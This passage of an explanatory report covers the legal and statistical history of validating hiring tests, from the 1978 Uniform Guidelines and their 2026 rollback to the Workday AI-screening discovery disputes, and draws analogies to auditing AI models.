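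### Which records have a counterpart in AI

Much of the list carries over to a hiring program, and some of it carries over to a frontier model.

| Record under the Guidelines | Closest counterpart for an AI system |
|---|---|
| Test questions, application forms and other requirements | Inputs, including input features |
| Job analysis | Description of the intended uses |
| Criterion, rating forms and instructions to raters | Labels in the training data, and instructions for grading test answers |
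| Research sample | Training data, if the developer used it to set the weights; otherwise test data |
| Averages, spreads and correlations for each group | Test results for each group or use |
| Weights for parts of a test, and the passing score | Scoring formula and decision threshold |
| Alternatives investigated | Other models or versions that the developer tried |
| None | Activations and gradients |

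Most of these counterparts are outside-the-box information. An employer could produce nearly the whole report without letting anyone run the test, and an AI developer could produce much of the equivalent without giving anyone access to its model.

The item on weights comes closest to model internals. If a hiring program adds up five weighted features, the five weights are the whole model, and a reader can easily see whether distance from the workplace counts for more than experience. A list of the billions of weights in a large model would formally meet the same requirement, but a reader could learn almost nothing from the list alone.

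Nothing in the Guidelines corresponds to activations. A written test has no intermediate values to record, because whatever happens between the question and the answer happens in the applicant's head. The Guidelines also steer employers toward behavior that another person can see or hear. The agencies had nothing like activations to ask for in 1978, so the omission is not evidence that auditors can do without activations.

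The rule for identifying commercial tests is also out of date. The report can identify a commercial test by title, form and publisher instead of attaching it. That works for a printed booklet because every copy of a given form is the same. But a software vendor can change a model every month and keep the product's name, so a report on an AI test would need to identify the exact version, and the vendor would need to keep a copy of it.

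### The Justice Department's case against the Guidelines

In February 2026 Andrea Lucas, who chairs the EEOC, asked the Justice Department whether Title VII's disparate impact provisions were constitutional as her agency applied them. The department's Office of Legal Counsel answered on June 9 that they were not.

Part of the opinion's case concerns the burden of proof and paperwork. It counts 34 essential items for a criterion-related study, 19 for a content study and 25 for a construct study, not counting the technical standards. It quotes the law professor Gail Heriot, who calls the requirements "incomprehensible" to the typical employer, and notes that a popular guide to them is 192 pages long. An employer that pays for a study may then have to pay for a lawsuit over whether it is good enough. The opinion argues that these costs discourage employers from trying new ways of hiring.

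The agencies' own conduct partly supports the complaint about complexity. They issued the Guidelines in August 1978, and by the following March five agencies had to publish a clarification, the EEOC's *Adoption of Questions and Answers to Clarify and Provide a Common Interpretation* (1979).

The count of 34 overstates the work somewhat. About a dozen of the items apply only in particular circumstances, such as when the employer grouped several jobs or corrected its statistics. One item is the name and address of a contact person. Others, such as sample size and average scores, belong in any competent research report. But someone still has to carry out the research, which probably accounts for most of the cost.

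The Office of Legal Counsel also argues that the Guidelines require more than Title VII does. The business necessity standard does not mention validity studies. According to the opinion, a practice need only be a reasonable way of serving a valid business purpose. The office considers aptitude tests, knowledge tests, background checks, SAT scores and high school graduation requirements "presumptively job-related", and says that only a practice with no plausible connection to the job can create liability.

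The challenger's task becomes harder. She has to prove that a specific practice caused the disparity, whereas under the Guidelines, the employer should find out which part of its process was responsible. She also loses if the cost or effectiveness of the alternative she proposes is reasonably debatable.

The opinion's constitutional argument builds on Justice Scalia's objection in *Ricci* to the incentives that disparate impact liability creates. The opinion adds that almost any hiring practice affects some group more than another, and that an employer often cannot know whether it needs a validity study until it has sorted its results by group. It concludes that the government is in effect pressing employers to discriminate by race, which the government could not lawfully do itself. To avoid this, the opinion would treat disparate impact only as a way to detect practices that are probably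 intentional discrimination.

The Guidelines themselves partly support this argument. They let an employer avoid validation by switching to another lawful procedure that eliminates the adverse impact, and the new procedure has to be only "as job related as possible". An employer with a tight budget could reasonably read that as advice to correct the ratio without doing the validation research. The opinion relies on New Haven's decision in *Ricci* as its example and gives no figures on how many employers have done this.

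The Justice Department said in a press release that businesses could now use such tests without fear that a difference in results between groups would by itself violate Title VII.

### The reply from former officials

On July 1 a group of former EEOC leaders and practitioners, including former chairs Charlotte Burrows and Jenny Yang, published a rebuttal. *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026), an update from the law firm Husch Blackwell, summarizes the rebuttal.

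The former officials reject the claim that Title VII concerns only motive. Since 1964 it has also prohibited practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of job opportunities, and those words describe an effect. They add that the Supreme Court has applied both the rules on intent and the rules on impact for decades without finding a constitutional conflict. The Justice Department relies heavily on Justice Scalia's separate opinion in *Ricci*, which no other justice joined. It also cites *Louisiana v. Callais*, a 2026 decision about the use of race in drawing congressional districts. The former officials consider that case too different to settle a question about hiring.

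They object most strongly to the presumption that common tests are job-related. They think the presumption contradicts the law and the Supreme Court's decisions, and would encourage employers to use criteria that nobody has shown to matter for the job. They also argue that the Justice Department has no evidence that the established rules push employers into race-based decisions.

The former officials have the better argument about the presumption. The 1991 Act requires the employer to "demonstrate" that a practice is related to "the position in question". If a court presumes that an aptitude test is job-related, the challenger must prove that it is not, which is close to the *Wards Cove* rule that Congress overturned. The opinion's list also includes both kinds of requirement that the Supreme Court ruled against in *Griggs*, a high school diploma and an aptitude test. The Office of Legal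 Counsel responds by emphasizing the serious risk that Duke Power was discriminating on purpose, but the Court decided the case on the basis that it was not.

The dispute over incentives is harder to settle because it depends on how employers behave, and neither side bases its argument on measurements of that behavior.

The former officials also call disparate impact law "one of the few legal guardrails" that make employers examine whether automated systems create unjustified barriers. Husch Blackwell reports their concern that the opinion would leave employers free to use AI screening tools without validating them against the job. The presumption is easier to defend for a knowledge test, whose connection to the work anyone can judge by reading it, than for a program whose developer cannot fully explain its scores. The opinion does not list AI tools among its examples, but most such tools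 would easily pass its general test of whether a practice has any plausible connection to the job.

### Where the rules stood in December 2026

The federal government had largely stopped using disparate impact before it began to remove the Guidelines. According to the National Law Review, the EEOC had already stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims when it issued a plan on June 4, 2026, that prioritizes intentional discrimination.

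In July the federal personnel office, OPM, issued an interim rule that removed references to the Guidelines from the regulations on federal hiring. The rule took effect on publication, with 60 days for public comment. Federal agencies must still use hiring practices that are job-related, professionally developed and based on a sound job analysis, but the detailed description of how to prove this is gone.

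The EEOC split its own withdrawal into two rules. One would rescind the interpretive parts of the Guidelines, including the framework for validation. The agency listed that rule as ready for a final decision, which it planned to make in November 2026, with the rule taking effect in January 2027. In October it sent the rescission to the White House for review, as Law360 reported in *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. No final rule had been reported by early December, so the Guidelines apparently remained in the EEOC's regulations.

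The other rule would end the duty to keep impact records and validation documents. The EEOC treated it as a proposal requiring public comment and planned to publish it in July. It classed this rule as economically significant, but not the interpretive rule. Law firm Seyfarth's update *EEOC Identifies Broad Rulemaking Initiative Targeting Reporting Requirements* (2026) found no apparent reason for handling the two so differently. If the interpretive rule takes effect alone, employers would for a time have to keep validation records without any EEOC standard for a valid study.

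The EEOC has also been withdrawing related rules. In October it voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on applicants with criminal records (Colvin, 2026, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*). In December the commissioners voted 2–1 to end the annual reports in which companies with at least 100 employees give the race and sex of their workers (Hsu, 2026, *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race*). The agency argued that these reports are unnecessary for enforcement and burden employers (Greene, 2026, *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*).

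None of this changes Title VII or the Supreme Court's decisions. An opinion from the Justice Department does not bind the courts, and private plaintiffs and state agencies can still bring disparate impact claims. The National Law Review points out that the EEOC's rescission would not change how other agencies interpret the Guidelines. Judges might also still treat the validation principles as persuasive, since the principles reflect decades of research and case law. An employer that throws away its validity studies could be left without a defense against a disparate impact claim.

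Applicant data may be the greater loss. Seyfarth notes that the recordkeeping rules and the annual reports gave employers their legal basis for asking applicants and workers about race and sex. Without those rules, some employers may stop asking, and agencies could no longer rely on the Guidelines to draw an inference from missing records. A rejected applicant could still sue, but she might be unable to calculate an impact ratio for the employer's own applicants. She would then need outside figures, such as the 1960 census data that the plaintiffs used in *Griggs*.

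## Relying on validity studies done elsewhere, 1977 to 2023

Many employers have too few workers to run a useful validity study. Suppose the county employs 30 dispatchers and the true correlation between its test and job performance is 0.25. A study of all 30 could easily produce a correlation anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.6 by chance. The county would be better off relying on a study that a test publisher or a larger county had already done. Publishers also want employers to do this, because they can sell a test much more widely if one body of research supports its use everywhere.

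### The conditions for borrowing a study

The Uniform Guidelines let an employer rely on validity studies by other employers or test publishers "under certain circumstances" (*Use of other validity studies*, Code of Federal Regulations, 2000). The original study has to meet the usual documentation standards and clearly show that the test is valid. Job analyses must show that workers in the job studied and in the borrowing employer's job perform "substantially the same major work behaviors". The study should also examine whether the test is fair to each group that makes up a significant part of the borrowing employer's labor market. If it doesn't, an employer that is too small to investigate fairness itself may use the study for the time being.

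Even when duties are similar, the EEOC's text bars an employer from relying on a study done elsewhere if some other difference is likely to affect validity significantly. For example, a test of prior knowledge might predict performance in a county that trains new dispatchers for a week but not in one that trains them for six months. The agencies also encouraged employers to run studies together. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2000), a participant in a sound joint study needs no separate evidence unless its own situation differs in a way likely to affect validity significantly.

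An employer that relies on a validity study done elsewhere is still responsible for the evidence. The Guidelines caution employers to make sure, before they buy a test, that the publisher has the necessary information and will provide it. Otherwise an employer could have to defend the test in court with only the publisher's manual.

These conditions suit small employers fairly well, because a job analysis does not need a large sample. A county with five dispatchers can describe their work about as well as a county with 500.

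### Pooling many small studies

Frank Schmidt and John Hunter, two industrial psychologists, proposed a much broader way of borrowing validity evidence in 1977. Studies of the same type of test had produced very different correlations in different workplaces, and many psychologists had concluded that a test's validity depended on the workplace. Schmidt and Hunter argued that much of the variation was due to chance. Their approach, validity generalization, pools the studies and estimates how much validity really varies.

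If studies have $n$ workers each and an average correlation of $\bar{r}$, chance alone should give their results a variance of about

$$\frac{(1-\bar{r}^2)^2}{n-1}$$

Suppose 20 studies of 68 workers each have an average correlation of 0.25 and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 0.13. The variance is 0.13 squared, or about 0.017. By the formula, chance accounts for about 0.013 of that, or more than three-quarters. The remaining standard deviation is about 0.06, which suggests that the test works about equally well in most of these workplaces.

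The analyst then corrects the average upward for two things that make an observed correlation too low: noise in managers' ratings and range restriction.

### Correcting for people the employer did not hire

Range restriction arises because the county has performance data only for the dispatchers it hired. Their test scores run from 28 to 40, while applicants' scores may run from 5 to 40. The dispatchers differ less in ability than the applicants do, so other influences on performance, such as sleep or a difficult manager, matter more. The correlation between test scores and performance is therefore lower among the dispatchers than it would be if the county had hired everyone.

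Let $r$ be the correlation among employees, and let $U$ be the standard deviation of applicants' scores divided by that of employees' scores. The usual correction is

$$r_c = \frac{rU}{\sqrt{1 + r^2(U^2 - 1)}}$$

With an observed correlation of 0.25 and applicants' scores 1.5 times as spread out as employees',

$$r_c = \frac{0.25 \times 1.5}{\sqrt{1 + 0.0625 \times 1.25}} = \frac{0.375}{1.038} \approx 0.36$$

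If the analyst first corrects for ratings with a reliability of 0.60, the 0.25 becomes 0.32. Correcting for range restriction then raises it to 0.46. Together, the two corrections nearly double the figure without any new data on workers.

In 1998, Schmidt and Hunter summarized decades of such research and put the validity of cognitive ability tests at 0.51. They published only corrected values. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, counted more than 6,500 citations of this summary. According to Murphy (2023), psychologists widely accepted for almost 25 years that these tests were among the best predictors of job performance.

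### Atlas Paper Box

Hunter also defended validity generalization in court, in a case involving the Atlas Paper Box Company of Chattanooga, Tennessee. The company had 25 to 30 office workers, and from 1969 it tested applicants for those jobs with the Wonderlic, which Duke Power and Albemarle had also used. It set a target score of 25 for every office job, although the publisher recommended 21 for typists, 19 for file clerks and 18 for telephone operators. Just over a quarter of white applicants reached 25, compared with well under a tenth of Black applicants. In 15 years the company hired 121 white office workers and no Black ones.

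Atlas had never formally validated the test. The trial judge excused this because a study of such a small staff would have been "statistically meaningless". He relied instead on evidence from other businesses that cognitive ability tests predict job success better than any other single measure.

The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed the trial court's decision in *Equal Employment Opportunity Commission v. Atlas Paper Box Company* (1989). Hunter, the company's expert witness, had not visited the office or studied its jobs. The majority ruled that validity generalization was "not appropriate" here because Atlas needed an on-site investigation to show that its jobs resembled those in the earlier studies. The judges left open whether the company could justify using the Wonderlic for clerical jobs and sent the case back to the trial court.

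The judges had other reasons to distrust Atlas. It had hired 29 white workers who scored below 25, and it had raised some white applicants' scores but no Black applicants' scores. The ruling therefore reflected Atlas's conduct as well as the judges' view of a statistical method.

Judge Julian Cook, who wrote separately, called Hunter's theory "totally unacceptable" as a matter of law because it assumed that intelligence tests are valid for every job. He recalled a 1982 case about Detroit's fire department in which Hunter had testified that cognitive ability correlates highly with being a good lemon picker. Cook also objected that Hunter had not read the studies that another of the company's experts had compiled.

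The trial judge was right that a correlation from 30 people would have been nearly useless, but Atlas could still have compared its jobs with those in the published studies. Even a sound general finding that the Wonderlic predicts clerical performance would not have explained why a telephone operator needed a score of 25.

Earlier judges had raised the same objection. In 1976 a federal appeals court refused to presume that all the maintenance crafts at a Scott Paper mill required the same skills, because the company's expert had not shown that the jobs he had studied were similar.

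### The cut from 0.51 to 0.31

In 2022 Paul Sackett and three other psychologists argued that researchers had been overcorrecting for range restriction for decades. They accepted the formula but objected to the values of $U$ that researchers put into it.

Few studies report how much more widely applicants' scores varied than employees' scores. Researchers who pooled studies therefore applied the average $U$ from those that did to all the others. The studies that reported it were generally predictive ones, which had applicants' scores to compare. But about 80% of the pooled studies were concurrent, and the employers in those had usually hired their staff by a method other than the test.

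Hiring by another method restricts test scores much less. Suppose an employer hired its staff by interview, and the applicants' interview scores were 1.5 times as spread out as those of the people it hired. If interview scores have a correlation of 0.5 with the test, the spread of test scores among employees, as a fraction of the spread among applicants, is

$$\sqrt{1 - 0.5^2\left(1 - \frac{1}{1.5^2}\right)} \approx 0.93$$

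$U$ for the test is then about 1.08 rather than 1.5. Correlations between different kinds of selection procedure are generally 0.5 or lower, so Sackett and colleagues expected little range restriction in most concurrent studies. They made no correction where they saw no sound basis for estimating the restriction, because they thought it better to underestimate validity than to overestimate it.

Their validity estimate for cognitive ability tests was 0.31. The estimate for unstructured interviews fell from 0.38 to 0.19. The estimate for structured interviews, in which applicants typically answer the same questions, fell from 0.51 to 0.42 but moved to the top of the list.

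Cognitive ability tests had the largest gap between Black and white test takers of any procedure on the list, about 0.8 standard deviations. Under the old estimates, dropping the ability test from a set of six procedures reduced the set's combined validity from 0.66 to 0.46. Under the new ones, it reduces validity only from 0.61 to 0.56. The new figures could therefore help a challenger in a lawsuit argue that an alternative without the ability test would serve the employer nearly as well.

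She would still need evidence about the job in question, because these figures are averages. The estimated validity of ability tests varies between settings with a standard deviation of 0.14, and is below 0.13 in about one setting in ten. A county that relies on the average does not know whether its own setting is one of those.

### The replies

Critics objected that concurrent studies can also have substantial range restriction. Oh, Le and Roth (2023), in *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*, identified conditions under which this happens. For instance, an employer might validate a new vendor's test on staff it hired with a very similar one. Sackett's team agreed this was possible but thought it implausible that most of the pooled studies were like that.

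Other critics defended the data behind the old estimate. Hunter had used studies of the General Aptitude Test Battery, a set of tests from the US Employment Service. He did not have the spread of applicants' scores, so he combined the scores of employees from many jobs and used their spread instead. This combined spread was about 50% larger than the average spread within a single study.

In *A reply to commentaries on "Revisiting the design of selection systems"*, Sackett, Berry and colleagues repeated this analysis using raw data on about 38,000 people from newer studies of the same tests. They reduced the combined spread by 10%, because earlier research had found that applicants for one job vary less than people across all jobs. The result was only 6% larger than the average spread within a study. They also cited Salgado and Moscoso, who in 2019 had re-examined hundreds of technical reports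 behind Hunter's data and found less restriction than he had.

The choice of ratio makes a large difference to the corrected value of an observed correlation of 0.25. The last column also corrects for ratings with a reliability of 0.60, the value Sackett's team generally used.

| Basis for the ratio | $U$ | Range restriction only | Both corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunter's analysis | 1.50 | 0.36 | 0.46 |
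| Hunter's analysis, with the 10% reduction | 1.35 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Salgado and Moscoso, with the 10% reduction | 1.16 | 0.29 | 0.37 |
| Newer raw data, with the 10% reduction | 1.06 | 0.26 | 0.34 |
| No correction for range restriction | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.32 |

These figures are approximate, because the formula strictly applies only when an employer hired on the test alone. They still suggest that 0.51 was too high. But making no correction means assuming that $U$ is exactly 1, which is probably a little too low, and Sackett's team acknowledged that their approach may modestly underestimate validity.

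The two sides also disagreed about a 1984 review by Schmitt and colleagues. Critics quoted its finding that concurrent and predictive studies produce roughly equal correlations. Sackett and colleagues pointed out that the rest of the sentence reports lower correlations where the employer had used the test for hiring. For cognitive ability tests, the average correlations were 0.34 in concurrent studies, 0.30 in predictive studies that did not use the test to hire, and 0.26 in those that did. This supports Sackett's side, since combining the two kinds of predictive study hides the difference between them.

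Griebie and colleagues (2022), a team that included Sackett, pooled 113 studies from this century and found an even lower average correlation of 0.16, or 0.23 after correction. The studies behind the 0.51 estimate were all at least 50 years old, and many concerned manufacturing jobs. Critics suspected that the newer sample favored studies designed to promote rival tests. Sackett's team later compared the possibly biased studies with the others and found no difference, though they called the check preliminary. Several of the critics continued the argument in Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues (2025), *In defence of cognitive ability testing*.

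### What a reader had to see

A reader could not have discovered any of this from the figure of 0.51 alone. She also needed the observed correlation, the size of each correction and the source of the ratio $U$. She had to know which studies were concurrent and whether the employers had used the test for hiring, but many of the pooled analyses did not separate studies on these points. Researchers who tested Hunter's ratio went back to technical reports and raw scores, but did not need to see the test questions.

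Someone still had to examine the records after they were published. A journal reviewer asked Sackett's team, "Why didn't you publish this 40 years ago?" Meanwhile, practitioners had been getting lower correlations in their own studies, and some had wondered what they were doing wrong. Some consultants worried about having to tell clients that they had overstated their products' value.

AI developers also report adjusted figures and reuse old results. A developer might estimate how often its model gives dangerous answers, then adjust the estimate for mistakes made by the grading software. An evaluator who sees only the final rate cannot tell whether the adjustment was based on conversations similar to those in the test. She would need the unadjusted count and the sample of grading mistakes used to adjust it. If the developer then applies the rate to a newer version of the model, it is borrowing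 a study, and she would also need evidence that the two versions behave alike in the relevant uses.

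## Who could obtain tests, scores and validation files, 1979 to 2026

The employer that uses a hiring test or the company that sells it holds most of the evidence about it, and an outsider needs some legal power to see that evidence. A union can ask for information it needs to represent its members, and the EEOC can issue a subpoena. Someone who sues can use discovery, in which each side must give the other relevant material. Courts have attached different conditions to each power. A lawsuit against the software company Workday has been testing how much discovery can reveal about an AI hiring tool.

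### Detroit Edison and the union's psychologist

In 1971 the Detroit Edison Company wanted to fill six instrument technician jobs at its power plant in Monroe, Michigan. Ten employees in the plant's bargaining unit applied, but none got an acceptable score on the company's aptitude tests. The company gave the jobs to people outside the unit. The union filed a grievance, arguing that the testing was unfair and that the company had passed over senior workers.

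Federal labor law requires an employer to bargain in good faith, which includes giving a union the information it needs to handle a grievance. The union asked Detroit Edison for the tests and the applicants' answer sheets and scores. The company handed over its validation studies and an outside consultant's report on its testing program, but withheld the tests, answer sheets and scores. It argued that if the questions leaked, future applicants could learn the answers and the tests would stop measuring aptitude. It had also promised to keep applicants' scores confidential. The company was willing to show the tests and answer sheets to an industrial psychologist of the union's choice, and to release the scores of any employee who consented.

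The National Labor Relations Board, which enforces labor law, ordered Detroit Edison to give its tests and employees' scores directly to the union. The Board limited what the union could do with the tests and required it to return them. In *Detroit Edison Co. v. NLRB* (1979), the Supreme Court ruled that these restrictions did not protect the tests well enough, because it was doubtful that a court could punish the union for breaking them and someone might reveal the questions by accident. The Court also ruled that the company did not have to release scores with names attached unless the employees agreed.

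The company's offer to show the tests to a psychologist was a reasonable compromise. An expert could read every question, check the scoring and tell the union whether the tests suited the job, and the company would not have to replace them. Requiring workers' consent to release their scores had a greater drawback. Workers who did badly may be reluctant to consent, and an analysis of only those who agree could misrepresent the group. Scores without names would be enough to compare pass rates, but not to check whether the company had marked a particular worker's test correctly.

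Test security also matters in AI audits, but there the evaluator is usually the one who needs to protect the questions. A developer that knew the questions could train its model to answer them well, much as an employee with a leaked test could memorize the answers.

### What the EEOC could subpoena

The EEOC has broader powers than a union. Once someone files a charge of discrimination, the agency has a right under Title VII to evidence relevant to the charge and can ask a federal court to enforce a subpoena. It has the same powers under the Americans with Disabilities Act.

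In 1985 the University of Pennsylvania refused tenure to Rosalie Tung, an associate professor at its business school. She filed a charge alleging discrimination based on race, sex and national origin, and named five men she said the university had treated better. The EEOC subpoenaed her tenure file and theirs. The university withheld other scholars' confidential letters assessing the candidates and records of internal discussions. It argued that reviewers would stop being candid if they knew outsiders might read what they wrote.

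The Supreme Court unanimously refused to create a privilege for peer review files in *University of Pennsylvania v. EEOC* (1990). Justice Harry Blackmun wrote that Congress had extended Title VII to universities in 1972 without exempting peer review, and that any proof of discrimination in a tenure decision was likely to be in those files. He thought the feared loss of candor among reviewers was speculative. The EEOC had to show only that the files were relevant. Title VII already included a safeguard, which makes it a crime for EEOC staff to publish the files before a lawsuit begins.

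The agency can also seek records from the company that made a test. Vicky Sandy, who has hearing and speech impairments, applied in 2007 to be a cashier, bagger or stocker at a Kroger supermarket in West Virginia. Kroger gave applicants a personality test from Kronos, a software company, and Sandy scored 40%. The store did not hire her, and Kroger told the EEOC that her score was part of the reason. Although nobody had filed a charge against Kronos, the agency subpoenaed it for the test manuals, the validation studies and anything about the test's effect on people with disabilities. The agency later extended the request to race.

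A trial judge limited the subpoena to the jobs Sandy had applied for and to Kroger's stores in West Virginia, and issued a confidentiality order restricting what the EEOC could do with the material. In *EEOC v. Kronos* (2010) the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, removed the limits on place, time period and type of job. Kroger used the test nationwide, so evidence from other stores and jobs could help explain how it worked. But the judges did not let the EEOC investigate race, because Sandy's charge concerned only disability. They also sent the confidentiality order back for the trial judge to justify it better. In 2012 the Third Circuit found that the trial court had again narrowed the subpoena too far, but accepted that there was good cause to keep Kronos's material confidential.

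*Kronos* is a close precedent for an AI audit because the vendor held evidence that the employer may never have had. The EEOC gained access to the vendor's files on how it had built and checked its test. In an AI audit, such files would count as outside-the-box information. Kronos could not refuse to provide them, although it did get protection against its competitors.

*McLane Co. v. EEOC* (2017) arose from a dispute over access to test-takers' names. Damiana Ochoa had worked for eight years in a physically demanding job at McLane, a distribution company. When she returned from maternity leave, the company required her to pass a physical test. She failed it three times, and McLane fired her. The EEOC asked for data on everyone who had taken the test. McLane supplied each person's sex, job, score and reason for being tested, but withheld names and contact details.

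That was enough to calculate pass rates for men and women. The EEOC also wanted to interview the people tested, who might know, for instance, whether supervisors had excused some men from the test. The trial judge thought that names could not help show whether the test discriminated. The Supreme Court ruled that appeals courts should overturn a trial judge's decision on such a subpoena only for an abuse of discretion, and sent the case back without deciding whether the names were relevant. The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, still ruled for the EEOC, because the trial judge had applied too strict a standard of relevance.

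The EEOC has stopped enforcing disparate impact claims, so a rejected applicant can no longer rely on it to use these powers. She now has to sue and ask for the evidence herself.

### A software company as the employers' agent

Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He has a finance degree from Morehouse College, a historically Black college. He alleges that he has applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's hiring platform since 2017 and that every employer rejected him. He sent one application at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection less than an hour later. He says the qualifications for another job matched those for the contract work he was already doing at the same company.

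Mobley sued Workday itself, alleging discrimination based on race, age and disability. If a flaw in the employers' shared software led to his rejections, no single employer's records would show the pattern, because each employer might have rejected him only once or twice.

Workday replied that it sells software and is not anyone's employer. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rejected this defense in the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). Title VII and the federal laws on age and disability define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. She reasoned that if employers delegate their traditional job of rejecting applicants or advancing them to an interview, the agent that takes on that job can be liable, whether it uses people or software to do it.

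At the hearing, the judge had asked about a vendor whose tool, without the employers' knowledge, screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college. Workday's lawyer acknowledged that an employer would have to know about the screening to be liable for intentional discrimination. The judge concluded that nobody would be liable in that situation unless the vendor could be liable as an agent.

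The agent theory required Mobley to allege that the software takes part in decisions and does more than apply an employer's criteria by rote. Judge Lin rejected a separate theory that Workday is an employment agency, because Mobley had not adequately alleged that it finds workers for employers. At this stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual claims are true, so the ruling did not establish that Workday's software had rejected anyone.

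The EEOC supported Mobley in that dispute. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that the agency relied on its guidance about algorithms in hiring, which it later deleted. In April 2025 President Trump ordered the agency to stop using disparate impact in enforcement, and Mobley's case has continued without the EEOC.

### The age collective

In May 2025 Judge Lin let Mobley's age claim proceed provisionally as a collective action, in which people with similar claims can opt in. The collective Mobley proposed covers applicants aged 40 and over who used Workday's platform from September 24, 2020, and were "denied employment recommendations". Workday speculated that it could include hundreds of millions of people. The judge answered that a broad accusation naturally covers many people.

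Her *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) describes one of the tools, Candidate Skills Match, which extracts skills from an employer's job posting and an applicant's materials and compares them. The employer then sees a result of "strong", "good", "fair" or "low", or a note that the result is pending or that the program could not score the application.

Workday denied that this amounts to a recommendation. It added that customers can switch the feature off or ignore it, so applicants at different companies had different experiences. Judge Lin thought the applicants still shared one question, whether the system has a disparate impact on people over 40. If it does, they all had to compete on unequal terms, however much weight each employer gave the result. Her reasoning resembles *Teal*, where a fair final total did not excuse an unfair earlier step. To measure the feature's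 impact, an analyst would need each applicant's age and result, but not the employers' final decisions.

Workday also wanted Mobley to produce more proof because the two sides had already exchanged some evidence. The judge refused to raise the standard as discovery went on. If she did, she wrote, a company could hold back critical evidence until after the ruling and win because the other side didn't have it. Workday could challenge the collective later, on a fuller record.

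Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports that two months later she refused to exclude applicants whom employers had screened with technology Workday had recently acquired. The technology came from HiredScore, which Workday bought in 2024. HiredScore's tools include Spotlight, which rates how well an application fits a job, and Fetch, which suggests past applicants or other people for open positions.

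### A slow start on the evidence

The plaintiffs requested much of what employers were supposed to keep under the Uniform Guidelines. They asked for Workday's internal data and audit documents, the applicant records of several companies, and the group membership of the people in the data Workday had used to check its models for disparities.

In a May 2025 discovery order in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler accepted Workday's statement that the group membership data did not exist and denied the request for it. It is therefore unclear how Workday tested for bias, because calculating an impact ratio requires some indication of each person's group. The company may have used other data or another kind of test.

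The two larger disputes were over the audit documents, which Workday said were privileged, and the applicant records, which it said it did not own. Judge Beeler asked both sides for fuller arguments, but the plaintiffs never filed theirs.

In January 2026 Judge Lin wrote in an *Order Requiring Plaintiffs' Counsel to File Reply Explaining Their Delay* (2026) that the evidence strongly suggested the plaintiffs' lawyers had been "asleep at the wheel" for seven months. Workday had given them a list of its customers in October 2025, but they had not subpoenaed any of them. For months they had apparently not downloaded whole volumes of documents that Workday had produced. Workday's production was also incomplete, and the judge expected to allow more time.

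Some of the evidence was therefore missing because nobody had pursued it. An outsider with a right to see records also needs enough staff and money to exercise that right, and a small legal team suing a large software company may have neither.

### The order of May 29, 2026

In April 2026, the plaintiffs asked the court to make Workday produce its bias testing and its customers' applicant data. Judge Beeler refused both requests but ordered Workday to produce records about its own workforce. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain her reasons in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*.

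Workday said the bias-testing data, code and results all fell under attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer for the purpose of legal advice. The plaintiffs answered that privilege protects what a client tells a lawyer but not the underlying facts, a rule the Supreme Court stated in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981). They argued that code written by data scientists is an engineering product even when a lawyer is involved.

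Judge Beeler accepted the rule but did not think it fit this case. Houston Harbaugh's *The Black Box Stays Partially Closed* explains that she relied on *Suboh v. Bellsouth*, a 2004 decision from Georgia. That court held that the raw data behind a statistical analysis are not privileged, but a lawyer's choices about what to compile and how to analyze it can be, because they may reveal the lawyer's thinking.

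Three facts about Workday's testing persuaded her. Its lawyers had curated the data rather than merely telling others to run a test. The overall purpose was legal advice rather than business use. And Workday had not submitted the data to a regulator. An in-house lawyer's declaration supported these points, and Workday had restricted the material to people who needed it for the legal advice.

The plaintiffs argued that Workday had waived the privilege in any case. They pointed to its published "AI Fact Sheet", in which it told readers that it tests for bias. They also said that it had failed to keep audit data from 2023 and 2024, and had shown its 2023 testing of HiredScore's Spotlight to an outside auditor. Judge Beeler disagreed, because mentioning outside court that the tests exist does not waive privilege over them, and Workday had not argued in the lawsuit that its tests proved its tools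 were fair. If it did, it would risk having to disclose them.

Accounts of the ruling differ on whether Workday had to produce its historical audit data. Silva Blanco, Medeiros and Ross (2026), in *Behind the Privilege Shield*, reportedly write that Workday had to produce the data underlying its bias audits and could withhold only the analyses. But Maatman and colleagues and Houston Harbaugh both report that the judge denied the request for bias-testing data, and Houston Harbaugh adds that her ruling covered the data and code as well as the results. The workforce records are the only material they describe her ordering Workday to produce. By their accounts, this order did not require Workday to produce the historical data, though it may have produced some separately.

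Judge Beeler ruled that the plaintiffs had not shown that Workday controlled its customers' applicant data. Rule 34 of the federal court rules requires a party to produce material in its "possession, custody, or control". Workday's software processes the applications, but under its contract each customer owns its content. According to CDF Labor Law's *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026), the contract also requires each customer's data to be stored separately and limits when Workday may disclose them. The plaintiffs pointed to a clause allowing disclosure where the law requires it, but the judge ruled that this did not give Workday a legal right to obtain the data on demand.

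They could still go to the employers, as Workday itself had suggested, according to Seyfarth's *Andy Scroggins Discusses Workday Dispute Signaling Shift in AI Bias Litigation* (2025). But some of the companies they had already subpoenaed were telling them to ask Workday. The judge encouraged everyone to work together.

The plaintiffs had also wanted applicants' names and other details restored to anonymized data. Judge Beeler did not need to decide this, because the plaintiffs had admitted in their subpoenas to employers that they didn't need names.

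Workday did have to produce its filings with the office that oversees federal contractors and its EEO-1 reports, the yearly counts of workers by race and sex that the EEOC has since voted to abolish. Workday uses the same AI tools to hire its own staff, so these documents could show what it knew about possible disparities. They are weak evidence about anyone Workday does not employ, because an EEO-1 report counts only a company's employees, not the applicants it rejected, and contains no scores or ages.

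### Should bias testing be privileged?

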